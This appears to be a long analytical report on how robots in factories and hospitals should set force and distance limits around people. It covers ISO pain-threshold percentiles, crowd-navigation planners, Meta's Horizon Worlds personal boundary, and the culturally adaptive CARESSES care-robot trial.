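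People's pain thresholds differed widely. At the pad of the index finger on the non-dominant hand, the median was 58 N, but one person in ten reported pain at 35 N or less, and one in ten reported none until 102 N or more. At the chewing muscle, the median was only 15 N, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 9 N and 26 N. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

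The effect of sex and age on pressure sensitivity is less settled than one study suggests. Cámara, Gharbo and Egloff note in *Age and Gender as Factors of Pressure Sensitivity of Pain-Free Persons* that earlier research suggested women and older people were more sensitive but disagreed substantially about how much. A person's threshold also varies from one time to another.

The four rules would give very different limits for the fingertip. A limit set at the median, 58 N, would allow forces that hurt half of the people tested. Protecting nine in ten would require a limit of 35 N, and protecting the most sensitive person would require an even lower one. ISO chose a different percentile.

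### The 75th percentile of what?

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) summarizes ISO/TS 15066 as a ban on any unintended contact that loads the body beyond the onset of pain. The specification rules out even slight injuries. A reader could easily conclude that a robot within the limits does not hurt people.

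How many people a pain limit protects depends on whose onset of pain it represents. According to Behrens and Pliske, the specification uses the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds. *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (Zimmermann, 2024), a presentation from the German insurers, gives the same basis for the load limit. By the time the pressure reached that level, about three in four of the people tested had already reported pain. The 75th percentile would protect three people in four if the limit were a comfort distance, because larger distances are more protective, but force and pressure are safer when they are lower.

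The published figures support this reading. The table compares the Mainz thresholds at two body sites, in N/cm², with the ISO/TS 15066 limits that Behrens and Pliske list.

| Site | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 34 | 66 | 182 | 110 |
| Index finger pad, non-dominant hand | 84 | 185 | 341 | 270 |

Both limits are well above the median, so more than half of the people tested had a threshold below the limit. If the thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale on each side of the median, the 75th percentiles are about 113 and 255, close to the limits, and the 25th percentiles are about 47 and 122. A limit below the thresholds of three people in four would therefore have to be less than half as high as the one ISO adopted.

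Even specialists can easily mix up percentiles. Behrens and colleagues suspect that the Mainz team's journal article mislabels its 90th percentiles as 80th, because the same numbers appear as 90th percentiles in the team's project report.

Under the formula from the start of the section, ISO's choice of the 75th percentile is the best limit for force if a newton above someone's pain threshold is only a third as bad as a newton the robot could have used but did not. The committee may not have thought of it that way, but that ratio would be hard to defend for contact that happened all day.

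A limit at which 75% of people would feel pain is easier to defend for accidents. Workers should seldom reach it, since the 2017 guidance tells designers to keep contact to a minimum and, as far as possible, away from the head. The pain is also slight, because the limit is based on the point at which pressure begins to hurt. But a delivery robot may reach its distance limit every time it passes someone in a corridor, and a discomfort rate of 75% would be intolerable there. A hospital that borrows "the 75th percentile" from factory practice should check that its limit leaves 75% of people comfortable, not uncomfortable.

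Standards could also leave pain out of their wording. KAN (2014), a German commission on occupational safety and standards, argued that standards should classify the severity of an injury by the measured load on the body rather than by the pain it causes. One advantage is that an inspector can check a load in newtons with an instrument. But someone still has to choose the limit, and buyers cannot learn from a table of newtons how many people a given load would hurt.

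### Sex and the make-up of the workforce

ISO had estimated the limits for blunt surfaces and for bumps from older literature, so they had a weaker basis than the Mainz pressures. The Fraunhofer IFF set out to replace them. Between 2015 and 2019 it tested 112 people, 68 men and 44 women, at 28 sites and collected about 29,000 results. For clamping, it used the same kind of machine as Mainz. For bumps, it swung a weighted pendulum at the body a little faster each time, up to 1.25 m/s, until the person said "stop". Participants wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before the blow. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous.

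Behrens and colleagues found different thresholds in men and women at some sites, so they built sex into the calculation. Their model uses a log-logistic curve, which resembles a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In its usual form, such a model puts the limit at percentile q at

L = exp(β₀ + β₁x) × (q ÷ (1 − q))^(1/α)

Here x is the proportion of men in the group. The number β₀ sets the typical threshold for women, β₁ sets how much higher it is for men, and α describes how closely the individual thresholds cluster. Behrens and colleagues kept ISO's 75th percentile and set x to 0.7 for a workforce that is 70% male.

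Suppose the median pain threshold at a site is 100 N for women and 140 N for men, and α is 3.5. The 75th percentile is then 137 N for women and 192 N for men. With x at 0.7, the model gives a limit of 173 N, and at that force 87% of the women are in pain but only 68% of the men. The women are in the same position as group B in the corridor. To keep the share of women in pain to 75%, a designer would have to lower the limit to 137 N, which would still put 48% of the men in pain.

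Behrens and colleagues justify their 70% by pointing out that women make up less than 30% of the workforce in European manufacturing, so the assumption gives women slightly more weight than a head count would. The model makes this judgment visible because anyone can enter another value of x, as a factory where most of the assemblers are women should. But a limit adjusted to the make-up of the workforce is still a percentile of everyone, and the share of men on a shift doesn't change how sensitive a woman's hand is.

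The model may also miss some sex differences. Behrens and colleagues included sex in the model for a site only if its effect was statistically significant in at least two of four test conditions. They cite an estimate that a test needs at least 41 men and 41 women to have a 70% chance of detecting a sex difference. Most tests at sites on the head involved ten of each. Leaving sex out of the model for such a site could easily be a mistake, though the study did not aim to measure sex differences.

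*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), from Kyung Hee University in South Korea and the Fraunhofer IFF, also takes the third quartile as the limit, but its sample is even narrower. All 37 participants were men aged 19 to 32, because too few women applied. If men do have higher thresholds, the third quartile for young men will be higher than that for a mixed workforce, and even more women will feel pain at forces below the limit.

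Disagreement over measurement matters at least as much as the choice of percentile. To check their methods against the Mainz study, Behrens and Pliske tested 11 people with the same kind of plunger. Pain began at similar forces to those found in Mainz, but at far lower pressures at most sites. Their 75th-percentile pressure was 80 N/cm² at the index finger pad of the non-dominant hand, compared with 270 in ISO/TS 15066, and 30 at the chewing muscle, compared with 110. They recommended replacing the Mainz values in future standards and pointed to a South Korean study with similar results.

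Eleven people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The pressure film also left parts of the plunger uncovered, so both teams had to estimate the missing readings. Still, moving from the 75th percentile to the 25th would roughly halve the fingertip limit, while accepting the Fraunhofer readings would cut it by 70%, so a committee that focused on the percentile could miss the larger source of error, which is the measurements.

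### Are limits based on pain too cautious?

Behrens and colleagues think the limits may instead be too strict. Limits set at the onset of pain will make robots slow, and the researchers question whether the protection justifies the lost productivity. Early findings suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. The researchers therefore want a wider discussion about whether future standards should permit somewhat more severe contact, up to the onset of injury.

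Han, Park and colleagues (2022) take a similar view in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*. They consider ISO's limits overly conservative and hoped their results would support less restrictive ones. They pressed a probe against 29 sites on each of 40 healthy men in their twenties, and recorded the onset of pain and the point at which the men could bear no more.

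"Too cautious" is a strange description of a limit that about three in four of the Mainz subjects found painful. The complaint would be stronger if the limit were at the 10th percentile of thresholds. Productivity is still a fair concern, because a robot that has to move very slowly may be useless, and a factory might then go back to a fenced machine and leave the tiring work to people.

The factor of three is also poorly supported. Behrens and colleagues mention only one pilot study that has examined the onset of injury in several people. None of their own participants was injured, even slightly. In Mainz, however, ten of the 100 subjects developed small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf, starting in the second of three rounds of testing. There were only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, and repeated pressing may have contributed to them. Even so, some healthy adults bruised at about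 the force where pain began, so an average factor of three gives them no margin.

Setting separate limits for bumps and clamping is a better way to recover some speed. Brief contact hurts less than clamping. For blunt surfaces, Behrens and colleagues calculated impact limits 1.1 to 2.7 times as high as those for clamping, depending on the part of the body. A robot that can't trap anyone could use the higher limits and move faster without causing pain in a larger share of people.

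### What ISO 10218 now says

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of the standard, incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. It puts the limits for clamping and bumping in Annex M, which is marked informative, meaning that it gives guidance rather than requirements. A manufacturer still can't ignore the subject, because the main text has sections on power and force limiting and on checking a robot against biomechanical limits. But a company can choose stricter figures, for example because many of its workers are women.

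The first part of the standard introduces a category of small robots called Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), from the Italian workplace insurer Inail, lists the conditions. The moving parts may weigh no more than 10 kg, the tool may move no faster than 25 cm/s, and the robot must be unable to exert more than 50 N. Safety functions on these robots can meet a lower reliability requirement because the robots are supposed to be too weak to do much harm.

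Ferraro and colleagues say that 50 N is below the Mainz limits for the onset of pain at every site on the body. They add that 50 N on the smallest permitted test area, 0.5 cm², gives 100 N/cm², which is also below the limits. But contact below the limits can still hurt people. At the chewing muscle, nine in ten Mainz subjects had reported pain by 26 N, and half by 66 N/cm². At the index finger, 50 N would have hurt about a third of them, if the thresholds follow the same kind of curve as before. A Class I robot can therefore cause a healthy adult pain, though it is probably unlikely to injure one.

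The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people near the robot are working adults. Its online description excludes uses in which the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025), so it does not cover the patients and visitors in the hospital corridor. The data also largely leave them out, because Mainz tested healthy people and the Fraunhofer physicians turned away anyone whose condition might cause complications or distort the results. DGUV warns that the Mainz thresholds cannot readily be transferred to people who are ill, so a hospital that copied the factory limits for a robot that lifts or washes patients would have no evidence about how many patients the robot would hurt.

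## Using a cautious default for everyone

The hospital has no usable figures for many of its patients and can't question every visitor, so it might choose one generous distance and have the robot stay at least that far from everyone. This cautious default would spare some people discomfort, but others would wait longer for whatever the robot is carrying.

### The case for a wide margin

Leaving too much room usually delays the robot by a few seconds, while leaving too little may startle a frail person into a fall. A hospital is also more likely to discover that its starting gap is too wide than too narrow, because late deliveries show up in its records and staff complain about them, but nobody writes down that a visitor stepped back.

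A uniform gap also protects people without their having to ask, so someone who wants distance because of a past assault doesn't need to tell anyone. In *Building Proactive and Instant-Reactive Safety Designs to Address Harassment*, Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the possible risks of telling people. They were designing a safety system for social virtual reality, where people wearing headsets meet as avatars. One idea was a badge above the avatar's head showing how close others could come. The eight gamers they interviewed liked being able to state a preference without a conversation, but feared that strangers would pick on people who wore a badge, for instance by shouting at someone who had asked for quiet. Liao and colleagues therefore tied the distance badges to a barrier that keeps others out.

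The interviews also suggest that a setting won't protect many people if they have to switch it on themselves. A former player of VRChat, a popular virtual world, had never heard of the "personal bubble" that keeps other avatars away. Another gamer pointed out that people under attack won't know which menu to open. Eight gamers are a small sample, but a hospital visitor has even less chance than a gamer of finding a robot's settings in time.

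Xie, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Personal Space in Social Virtual Worlds*, compared automatic protection with protection that people trigger themselves. Each of 195 people in Germany watched one of three two-minute videos, shown from the viewpoint of someone being followed and crowded by a stranger at a virtual concert. In one video the person could only run away and log out. In another, a bubble hid strangers who came too close, and in the third the person could block the stranger. Viewers rated how reliably they could have prevented the unwanted closeness, averaging 3.92 out of 5 with the bubble, 3.17 with blocking and 3.09 with neither. The bubble also made people feel safer than no protection did (3.62 against 2.82), but it had no detectable advantage over blocking on safety, trust, control or satisfaction. No participant took the role of a harmless stranger hidden by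 the bubble, so the experiment covers only the bubble's benefits.

People can also learn a single rule quickly. A visitor who has seen one robot pass knows what the next one will do if both keep the same gap. *Enabling Developers, Protecting Users* (S.B., Sabir and Das, 2024) argues that safety controls in virtual reality work less well because they differ between applications. A hospital with robots from three manufacturers could have the same problem.

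### Robots that freeze

A wide gap takes up space on both sides of the robot. To pass between two people, a robot of width w that must stay a distance d from each of them needs an opening of

2d + w

A robot 0.6 m wide needs a 1.2 m opening if the limit is 0.3 m, and a 3 m opening if the limit is 1.2 m. The hospital corridor is less than 3 m wide.

In a crowd, the difficulty grows with the square of the distance. If people are spread evenly, with ρ of them per square metre, the average number within a distance r of the robot is

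ρπr²

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) uses this estimate and gives the example of a hospital corridor that is nearly empty at night but holds up to two people per square metre at a shift change. At that density, an average of about nine people are within 1.2 m of the robot. The radius would have to shrink to 0.4 m to bring that average down to one.

A robot with a hard constraint of 1.2 m can then only wait. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe. Trautman (2013) added in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that the robot may make unnecessary manoeuvres instead of stopping. Part of the cause was that planners predicted people's movements separately from the robot's, as if nobody would make way for it.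 Both papers dealt with collisions, but a comfort margin around each person blocks the remaining paths even sooner. Stopping doesn't guarantee people their distance either, because they still have to squeeze past the robot.

Making the limit a soft constraint keeps the robot moving, but lets it pass closer to people and sometimes hit them. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a robot in a simulated factory with up to 50 people walking around. With ten people, the robot kept about 1 m from the nearest person and hit nobody. With more than about 20, its planner could find no path outside a personal zone of 1.2 m, and the robot began to come within intimate distance. Even with 50 people, it spent less than 2% of its time that close, but it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. The average density was still low, at about 24 m² per person, so the close passes and collisions came from clusters of people.

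One early remedy, from Trautman, Ma and colleagues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, was a planner that relies on people to cooperate in avoiding collisions, as pedestrians do with one another. They studied navigation in real crowds over 488 runs. Such a planner would have to rely less on cooperation from people with walking frames.

Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated robot by trial and error among 11 to 16 pedestrians in an arena 3 m square. They penalized it for coming close to people, but multiplied the total penalty by a factor η that shrinks as more people gather around:

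η × (penalty for person 1 + penalty for person 2 + …)

Lowering η in a crowd stops the penalties from outweighing the robot's goal, but it also makes each person's comfort count for less. If η falls to a tenth when ten people are nearby, each of them counts a tenth as much as someone the robot meets alone. In tests with up to 21 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in more than 99% of runs and froze much less than older geometric planners did. However, it hit someone in about 14% of runs, which is too often for a hospital.

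A robot can also keep moving by following the crowd. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to pick a group going its way and walk with it. The reward increases as the robot matches the group's speed and direction more closely and gets nearer to the closest member. The closeness term is exp(−d²), where d is the distance to that member. If d is in metres, the term is 0.78 at half a metre and 0.24 at 1.2 m. The robot is therefore rewarded for coming closer than a comfort limit would allow, although a separate controller penalizes it for getting too close to anyone. It froze less than other planners in simulation and made its way through dense crowds in a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka. However, the robot travels just behind the people it follows, and people were least comfortable with Pepper when it passed behind them, so the comfort of the people being followed would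 need to be measured separately.

### What people lose when a robot keeps back

Even a robot that never freezes will be slower with a wide margin. Suppose it carries a meal 60 m at 1 m/s, which takes one minute, but has to wait 20 seconds for each of six people. The trip then takes three minutes, and over 60 deliveries the waiting adds up to two hours. Patients in bed bear much of that delay, and they may be frailer than the visitors whose comfort the margin protects.

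Too much distance can also make it harder for a robot to understand people, but some extra distance can help it recognize gestures. In *Robots Have Needs Too*, Mead and Matarić report that their earlier system recognized speech adequately at less than 2.5 m, and face and hand gestures at 1.5 to 2.5 m. The average comfort distances they reviewed ranged from about 0.25 m to 1.8 m, and most were too short for gestures. Moving such a robot back from 1 m to 2 m would have improved its gesture recognition while keeping its speech recognition adequate. Only a distance beyond 2.5 m would have harmed both. Those figures are from about 2015, and newer equipment may well work over a wider range.

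Mead and Matarić then tested whether people would change their preferred distance to help a robot understand them. A hundred people, mostly students, used speech and pointing to tell a 1.3 m tall robot which of four boxes to look at. Each gave 50 instructions while the robot stood at ten different distances. The experimenters secretly controlled how often it responded correctly, and for 80 of the people they made it most accurate at one distance, somewhere between 0.75 m and 4.25 m.

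Before the task, people wanted the robot 1.14 m away on average. Afterwards, allowing for a general drift of 27 cm, those 80 participants had moved their preference about 54% of the way to the distance where the robot performed best, and 93% of the way to where they believed it performed best. They tended to underestimate long distances. By the fitted curve, they guessed about 2.8 m when the true best distance was 4.25 m. A user may therefore come to prefer a wide gap if it makes the robot more useful, but a passer-by who gives the robot no orders has no such reason to adapt. Mead and Matarić (2016), in *Autonomous human–robot proxemics*, went on to build a system that positions a robot according to how well it is likely to recognize speech and gestures.

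People may also read distance as coldness. According to the survey *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), a robot's spacing can make it seem disruptive and threatening, or accepting and friendly. This doesn't establish that a wider gap seems colder, but a robot that stops 2 m from a lonely resident's chair and calls across the room could easily seem aloof. At least nobody has a reason to take the distance personally if the robot keeps the same distance from everyone.

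A robot cannot keep a wide distance from someone it is lifting, washing or guiding. *Task-centric Optimization of Configurations for Assistive Robots* (2018) presents a method that positions a robot according to what its arm must reach. The method leaves out proxemics, although designers could add a term for comfort. The sensible exception is to drop the default distance for the person who has accepted help and keep it for everyone else.

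Even this exception can fail in a narrow space. A robot and the blind patient it guides side by side take up at least 1.1 m, so in a corridor 2.4 m wide they can leave at most 0.8 m between themselves and someone standing by the wall. A hard limit of 1.2 m would delay the patient to spare a stranger brief discomfort.

### Meta's Personal Boundary

Meta, which owns Facebook, has tried a cautious default with strangers, though it applied to their avatars rather than to robots. In December 2021, Meta opened Horizon Worlds, a virtual world for headset users, to adults in the United States and Canada. Shortly before that, a test user said a stranger had groped her avatar, according to Engadget's *Meta adds 'personal boundaries' to Horizon Worlds and Venues to fight harassment*.

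On 4 February 2022, Sharma, the vice president in charge of Horizon, announced the company's response in *Introducing a Personal Boundary for Horizon Worlds and Venues* (2022). Every avatar now had an invisible boundary that kept others almost 4 feet away, close to the outer edge of Hall's personal zone. If someone walked into it, the software stopped their forward movement, and neither person felt anything. Users couldn't turn it off. Sharma explained that an always-on boundary would "help to set behavioral norms" in a new medium, so Meta wanted it to teach people how to behave as well as protect them.

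Mixed's *Metaverse harassment* called the boundary a painful compromise and an emergency brake, because Meta had been advertising physical closeness as a reason to use virtual reality. People had to stretch out their arms to high-five. Liao and colleagues mention that new players thought the game was broken when a bubble like this was on by default, and that some users consider virtual touch an essential part of the experience.

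Less than six weeks later, on 15 March, Meta introduced three settings. The default, "On for People You Don't Know", kept the gap between users and anyone they did not follow back. "On for Everyone" applied it to friends as well, and "Off" removed it. When two people with different settings met, the more restrictive one applied to both. Under this stricter-setting rule, someone who had switched the boundary off still couldn't walk up to someone who had it on for everyone. Engadget's *Meta gives you more control over personal boundaries in Horizon Worlds* said the change suggested that no single solution makes everyone feel safe.

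In December 2023, Meta eased the barrier so that people could high-five more easily, while still keeping avatars a few feet apart. It also made avatars fade faster when they came too close. Meta had already announced, in its release notes for version 140 of Horizon Worlds, that two people who had just met could follow each other by high-fiving and holding the pose for two seconds. The default boundary applied to these people, so a strict one would have made it harder for them to connect this way.

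Meta took the opposite approach for children. Its *Understand the personal boundary setting in worlds* states that those aged 10 to 12 must keep the boundary on at all times, with "everyone" as the default setting. Teenagers can change the setting unless a parent locks it. Even "Off" now leaves a small boundary, so two avatars can't stand in the same place. Phone users can come close to one another, but the boundary still applies between them and headset users.

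Sharma credits users' feedback for the 2022 and 2023 changes but gives no figures on harassment or on how many people chose each setting. The history is therefore better evidence of which exceptions users wanted than of whether the boundary protected anyone.

Further evidence may be slow to arrive, because Horizon Worlds is moving away from headsets. On 17 March 2026, Meta announced that it would end headset support in June, but it reversed that decision about a day later after fans said they were "heartbroken", according to Euronews' *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* (2026). Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that the reversal did not cover worlds built with Meta's newer software, and that most of the platform is moving to a phone app for making and playing games.

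### From avatars to robots

A hospital could follow the order in which Meta made its changes. It could start with a wide gap between robots and all people, then let regular staff opt out and relax the limit for handing things over, while keeping the gap compulsory on the children's ward. It should also count how often people step back from the robots before and after each change, so that it doesn't rely only on complaints.

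Meta's mechanism transfers badly to robots. Its software has the exact position of both avatars and can stop either immediately. A robot has to estimate where people are, needs time to brake, and can't stop a person who walks up to it. Meta also told reporters that avatars could still move past each other, so nobody would get stuck in a corner or doorway. A robot takes up physical space, which is why it freezes.

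Everyone in Horizon Worlds has an account with a setting and can leave by taking off the headset, but a hospital visitor has no account with the robot, and a patient can't leave the ward. When two avatars meet, both users' comfort matters, but a robot has no comfort distance of its own, so any conflict is between the people around it, including whoever is waiting for its delivery.

### How the stricter-setting rule grows

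Meta's rule compares two people at a time. A robot in a waiting room often needs one limit for everyone present, either because it can't tell who wants what or because the limit concerns speed, which affects the whole room. Suppose that a share p of people want the wide limit and that groups form at random. The stricter-setting rule then imposes the wide limit on a group of n people with a probability of

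1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person in five wants the wide limit, the narrow one applies to a pair only when both people accept it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The wide limit applies to the other 36% of pairs. The table also shows what would happen if a majority had to want the wide limit, with ties going to the narrow one.

| People present | Stricter setting, one in 20 wants wide | Stricter setting, one in five wants wide | Majority, one in five wants wide |
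|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | under 1% |

In a busy waiting room, the stricter-setting rule is therefore almost the same as a cautious default. Someone who prefers the narrow limit would get it in only 13% of groups of ten, so the hospital would put effort into collecting everyone's settings but seldom use the narrow one.

The rule guarantees that everyone who asks for room gets it. In a large group, it also protects the privacy of the person who asked, because the others can't tell who it was, but in a pair the other person can work it out immediately.

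Real groups are less mixed than random ones, since families sit together and hospitals put patients with similar conditions on the same ward. If everyone who wanted the wide limit were on one ward, it would apply to every group there and to none elsewhere, which is only 20% of groups, whatever their size. A hospital should therefore count how often the wide limit would apply in each area before adopting the rule for the whole building.

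### Other ways to settle a disagreement

A majority vote satisfies more people at any one moment, but it gives a minority little protection. If one person in five wants the wide limit, someone who wants it would get it in 18% of groups of five and 2% of groups of ten. The vote would also overrule the same people day after day. If most of them use wheelchairs, the hospital would be repeating the problem with using an average, which hides a group's different preferences.

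Giving priority to whoever cannot leave is fairer because it considers how hard it is to get away. The patient in bed or the receptionist at the desk sets the limit, and visitors who can walk off adapt to it. Staff can apply much of this rule by place instead of by person, setting the robot to keep a wider gap at bedsides, in lifts and at reception desks, where nobody can easily move away. The robot then doesn't need to know anything about the person.

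The stricter-setting rule can fail when neither person can leave. Suppose two patients share a room, and one needs a robot's help to eat while the other wants the robot at least 2 m away. Following the rule would leave the first patient hungry. The meal should come first, and staff can reduce the other patient's discomfort by moving a bed or drawing a curtain.

Separate times or routes can prevent many of these conflicts. A robot can move laundry at night, when the corridor is nearly empty, and avoid it at shift changes unless the delivery is urgent. Liao and colleagues' virtual reality system similarly lets people look for quiet or uncrowded rooms, but a hospital can't add corridors as easily as a virtual world can add rooms.

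Someone also has to take the longer route. If the robot-free corridor is 200 m longer, the person who wanted distance from the robots has to walk the extra 200 m, and that person may be the one who finds walking hardest. It is usually better to send the robot the long way round, which adds 200 seconds to its trip at 1 m/s. Moving deliveries to the night also has a drawback, because the night porter would then meet most of the robots.

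## Adapting the limit to each person

The night porter may not mind a robot passing half a metre away, while a patient on the same ward wants it to keep more than a metre away. A robot that could tell them apart could use a different d_min for each. To set each value, it might ask the person, start from a profile of similar people, or learn from how the person reacts.

### Asking the person

A question to the person doesn't depend on assumptions about their country, sex or age. But a single yes or no reveals little. Someone who accepts 1.5 m could have any comfort distance below that. Suppose the true figure lies between 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and the robot always asks about the middle of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range, so after three answers its width is

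1 m ÷ 2³ = 12.5 cm

That is precise enough for a corridor, but the robot may have to ask some of the questions while standing too close to the person. A stop-distance test starting from 1.5 m would be kinder because it crosses the person's comfort limit only once.

People can also state a preference in their own words. In E²-CARE, the caregiving system from Cornell, a language model turns the preference into a rule. Wu and colleagues give each rule five parts: a part of the robot, a person or object, something to measure, the kind of limit and a threshold. The robot can measure distance, region, orientation or speed, so a user could ask it to move the spoon more slowly instead of keeping it farther away. The threshold is the weak point because a request like "Not so close, please" contains no number, and the model may supply 20 cm when the person meant a metre.

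Asking works best with people who meet the robot often, such as residents and staff. When a robot passes a stranger in under two seconds, stopping to ask a ten-second question would disturb them more than the pass. Some patients are asleep, confused or unable to speak, and a polite visitor may say everything is fine even when it isn't. Answers also go out of date, as they did during the pandemic, so people need an easy way to change them.

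### Starting from a profile

A profile gives the robot a setting for someone it has never met. Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues (2018), in *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic*, calculated a conversation distance from a person's nationality and sex. For nationality, they used social psychologist Geert Hofstede's 0-to-100 country scores for individualism, which is roughly how far a society expects people to look after only themselves and their immediate families.

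A program sorted the scores of 110 countries into a low and a high cluster. The clusters overlap, so a country can belong partly to both, as fuzzy logic allows. The program's rules assign a close distance to the low cluster and a far distance to the high one, and it blends the two according to how strongly the country belongs to each cluster. The average score for Arab countries, 38, gives 69.9 cm, and Germany's score of 67 gives 100.7 cm.

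Bruno and colleagues then added a rule that men want more room than women. The program now gave 63.6 cm for an Arab woman, 84.7 cm for a German woman, 87.5 cm for an Arab man and 109.3 cm for a German man.

These figures look much more exact than the knowledge behind them, which only distinguishes "close", "medium" and "far". Bruno and colleagues consider the nationality results consistent with the experiment in which Arab and German participants stood near Nao robots. The order of the two groups matches, but 100.7 cm is 15 cm more than the twelve Germans chose on average. The rule about sex adds about 24 cm for men, whereas women in the 42-country survey wanted slightly more distance from strangers. No one tested the calculated distances with a robot. National averages are also poor guides to individuals. For example, a German woman who wanted 1.1 m would get 25 cm too little from a rule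 based partly on her sex.

### How CARESSES stores and corrects a profile

CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that began in 2017, tried to use cultural profiles without treating everyone from a country alike. It developed software for the humanoid robot Pepper to help older people. In *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) describe the plan for the robot to start with what is common in a person's cultural group, then replace this with what it learns about the person. Starting from individuals alone would avoid stereotypes, but according to *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, a position paper by the same team, it takes either a long time or a large collection of data.

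*Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021) uses drinks to explain the software's three layers of knowledge. The bottom layer lists concepts from all the cultures covered, so an English user's robot also has entries for drinks that few English people choose. The next layer gives the probability that someone from a particular culture will like each drink. The top layer stores information about the individual user. If a user identifies as English, the robot initially rates them as more likely to prefer tea than coffee, and revises this if they turn out to prefer coffee. Users declare their own culture, so the robot does not have to infer it from their appearance.

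The robot can also use one answer to draw conclusions about related topics, using a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which new information about one item changes the estimates for others. *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019) reports a preliminary evaluation with 159 Italian and German volunteers, covering 122 habits, attitudes and social norms. The links reduce the number of questions, but they can also spread a mistake. For example, a resident who enjoys sumo wrestling may have no interest in anything else Japanese.

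This knowledge has to reach the planner, the software that chooses and orders the robot's actions, to affect how the robot moves. *Culturally aware Planning and Execution of Robot Actions* (Khaliq, Köckemann and colleagues, 2018) shows how this works when a robot approaches someone. The planner has a template for the action, with one state for a person the robot has not yet approached and another for a person it has. Timing constraints put these states in order. The knowledge base supplies the distance at which the robot stops, and the planner itself contains no cultural rules.

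Some customs require a different template, not just a different number. Khaliq and colleagues point out that many Asian cultures consider it rude to hand something over with one hand. For a user from such a culture, the knowledge base supplies a two-handed version, and the planner rules out carrying anything else at the same time.

In Khaliq and colleagues' demonstration, Pepper waved to an English user, greeted an Indian user with a namaste and bowed to a Japanese user. It approached all three to 1.0 m. They explain that they kept settings the same where no cultural difference was known, and that the robot should learn those settings from the individual. That is more defensible than the fuzzy-logic distances. What the robot learns about one user changes only that user's layer, so if one Japanese user wants 1.5 m, the robot doesn't keep further from other Japanese people.

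The early plans were less careful about touch. Transcultural nursing experts wrote scenarios to guide the project, and in one of them a robot hugs Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot, as part of its greeting, then asks whether she would like to be called Kyria Maria. She is pleased, but a real person might not be, and the robot doesn't ask about the hug. A profile can reasonably suggest which question to ask first, but it's a poor substitute for consent to physical contact.

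### The care-home trial

Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, tested the finished system in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. *The CARESSES study protocol* had set a target of 45 residents, 15 each from the English, Indian and Japanese cultures. Staff nominated 134 people, of whom 45 consented and 33 completed the trial: 15 English, 15 Indian and only 3 Japanese. Their average age was 82.

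The researchers randomly assigned residents to three groups. Of those who finished, twelve had a Pepper robot with the full cultural knowledge, eleven had a Pepper with a smaller, generic knowledge base and no information about their culture, and ten received their usual care without a robot. The generic version might ask an English resident about sumo wrestling, for example. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. Both versions adapted to each person's answers in the second week.

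The table gives average scores before and after. Emotional wellbeing is scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and loneliness from 8 to 32, where higher is worse.

| Group | Wellbeing before | Wellbeing after | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cultural knowledge | 83.0 | 89.3 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Limited version | 74.2 | 74.9 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| No robot | 82.8 | 67.6 | 15.7 | 16.5 |

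Residents with the culturally informed robot had significantly better emotional wellbeing than those with no robot, after adjustment for starting scores (p = .019). But about 15 points of the 21.5-point difference in how the two groups' scores changed came from a decline among residents without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see others get one.

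The robots had no detectable effect on loneliness (p = .28 for the culturally informed robot against usual care) or on physical health. Of the twelve outcomes in that comparison, only emotional wellbeing passed the usual 5% threshold. If the twelve tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 46% of the time, but the outcomes are related, so this is only a rough guide. The trial was too small to rule out modest benefits. Middlesex University's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020) announced a "small but positive impact on loneliness", which the trial could not distinguish from chance.

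Judging the cultural knowledge itself requires comparing the two robots, and Papadopoulos and colleagues report no significant difference between them in health or loneliness. The closest result, on how far emotional problems limited daily activities, had p = .066. For overall mental health, the article's text gives p = .065 for the comparison between the two robots, but its table gives that value for the comparison between the culturally informed robot and usual care. Residents also rated their robot's cultural competence on a scale up to 28. After two weeks, the full version averaged 22.4 and the limited one 21.3.

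The trial did not test a distance based on culture either. Although the project had three cultural knowledge bases available, researchers placed the robot within 3 feet (91 cm) of the resident and let the resident say how close it should stay. For safety, the robot remained there and only turned to face them.

### A greeting robot that reads badges and faces

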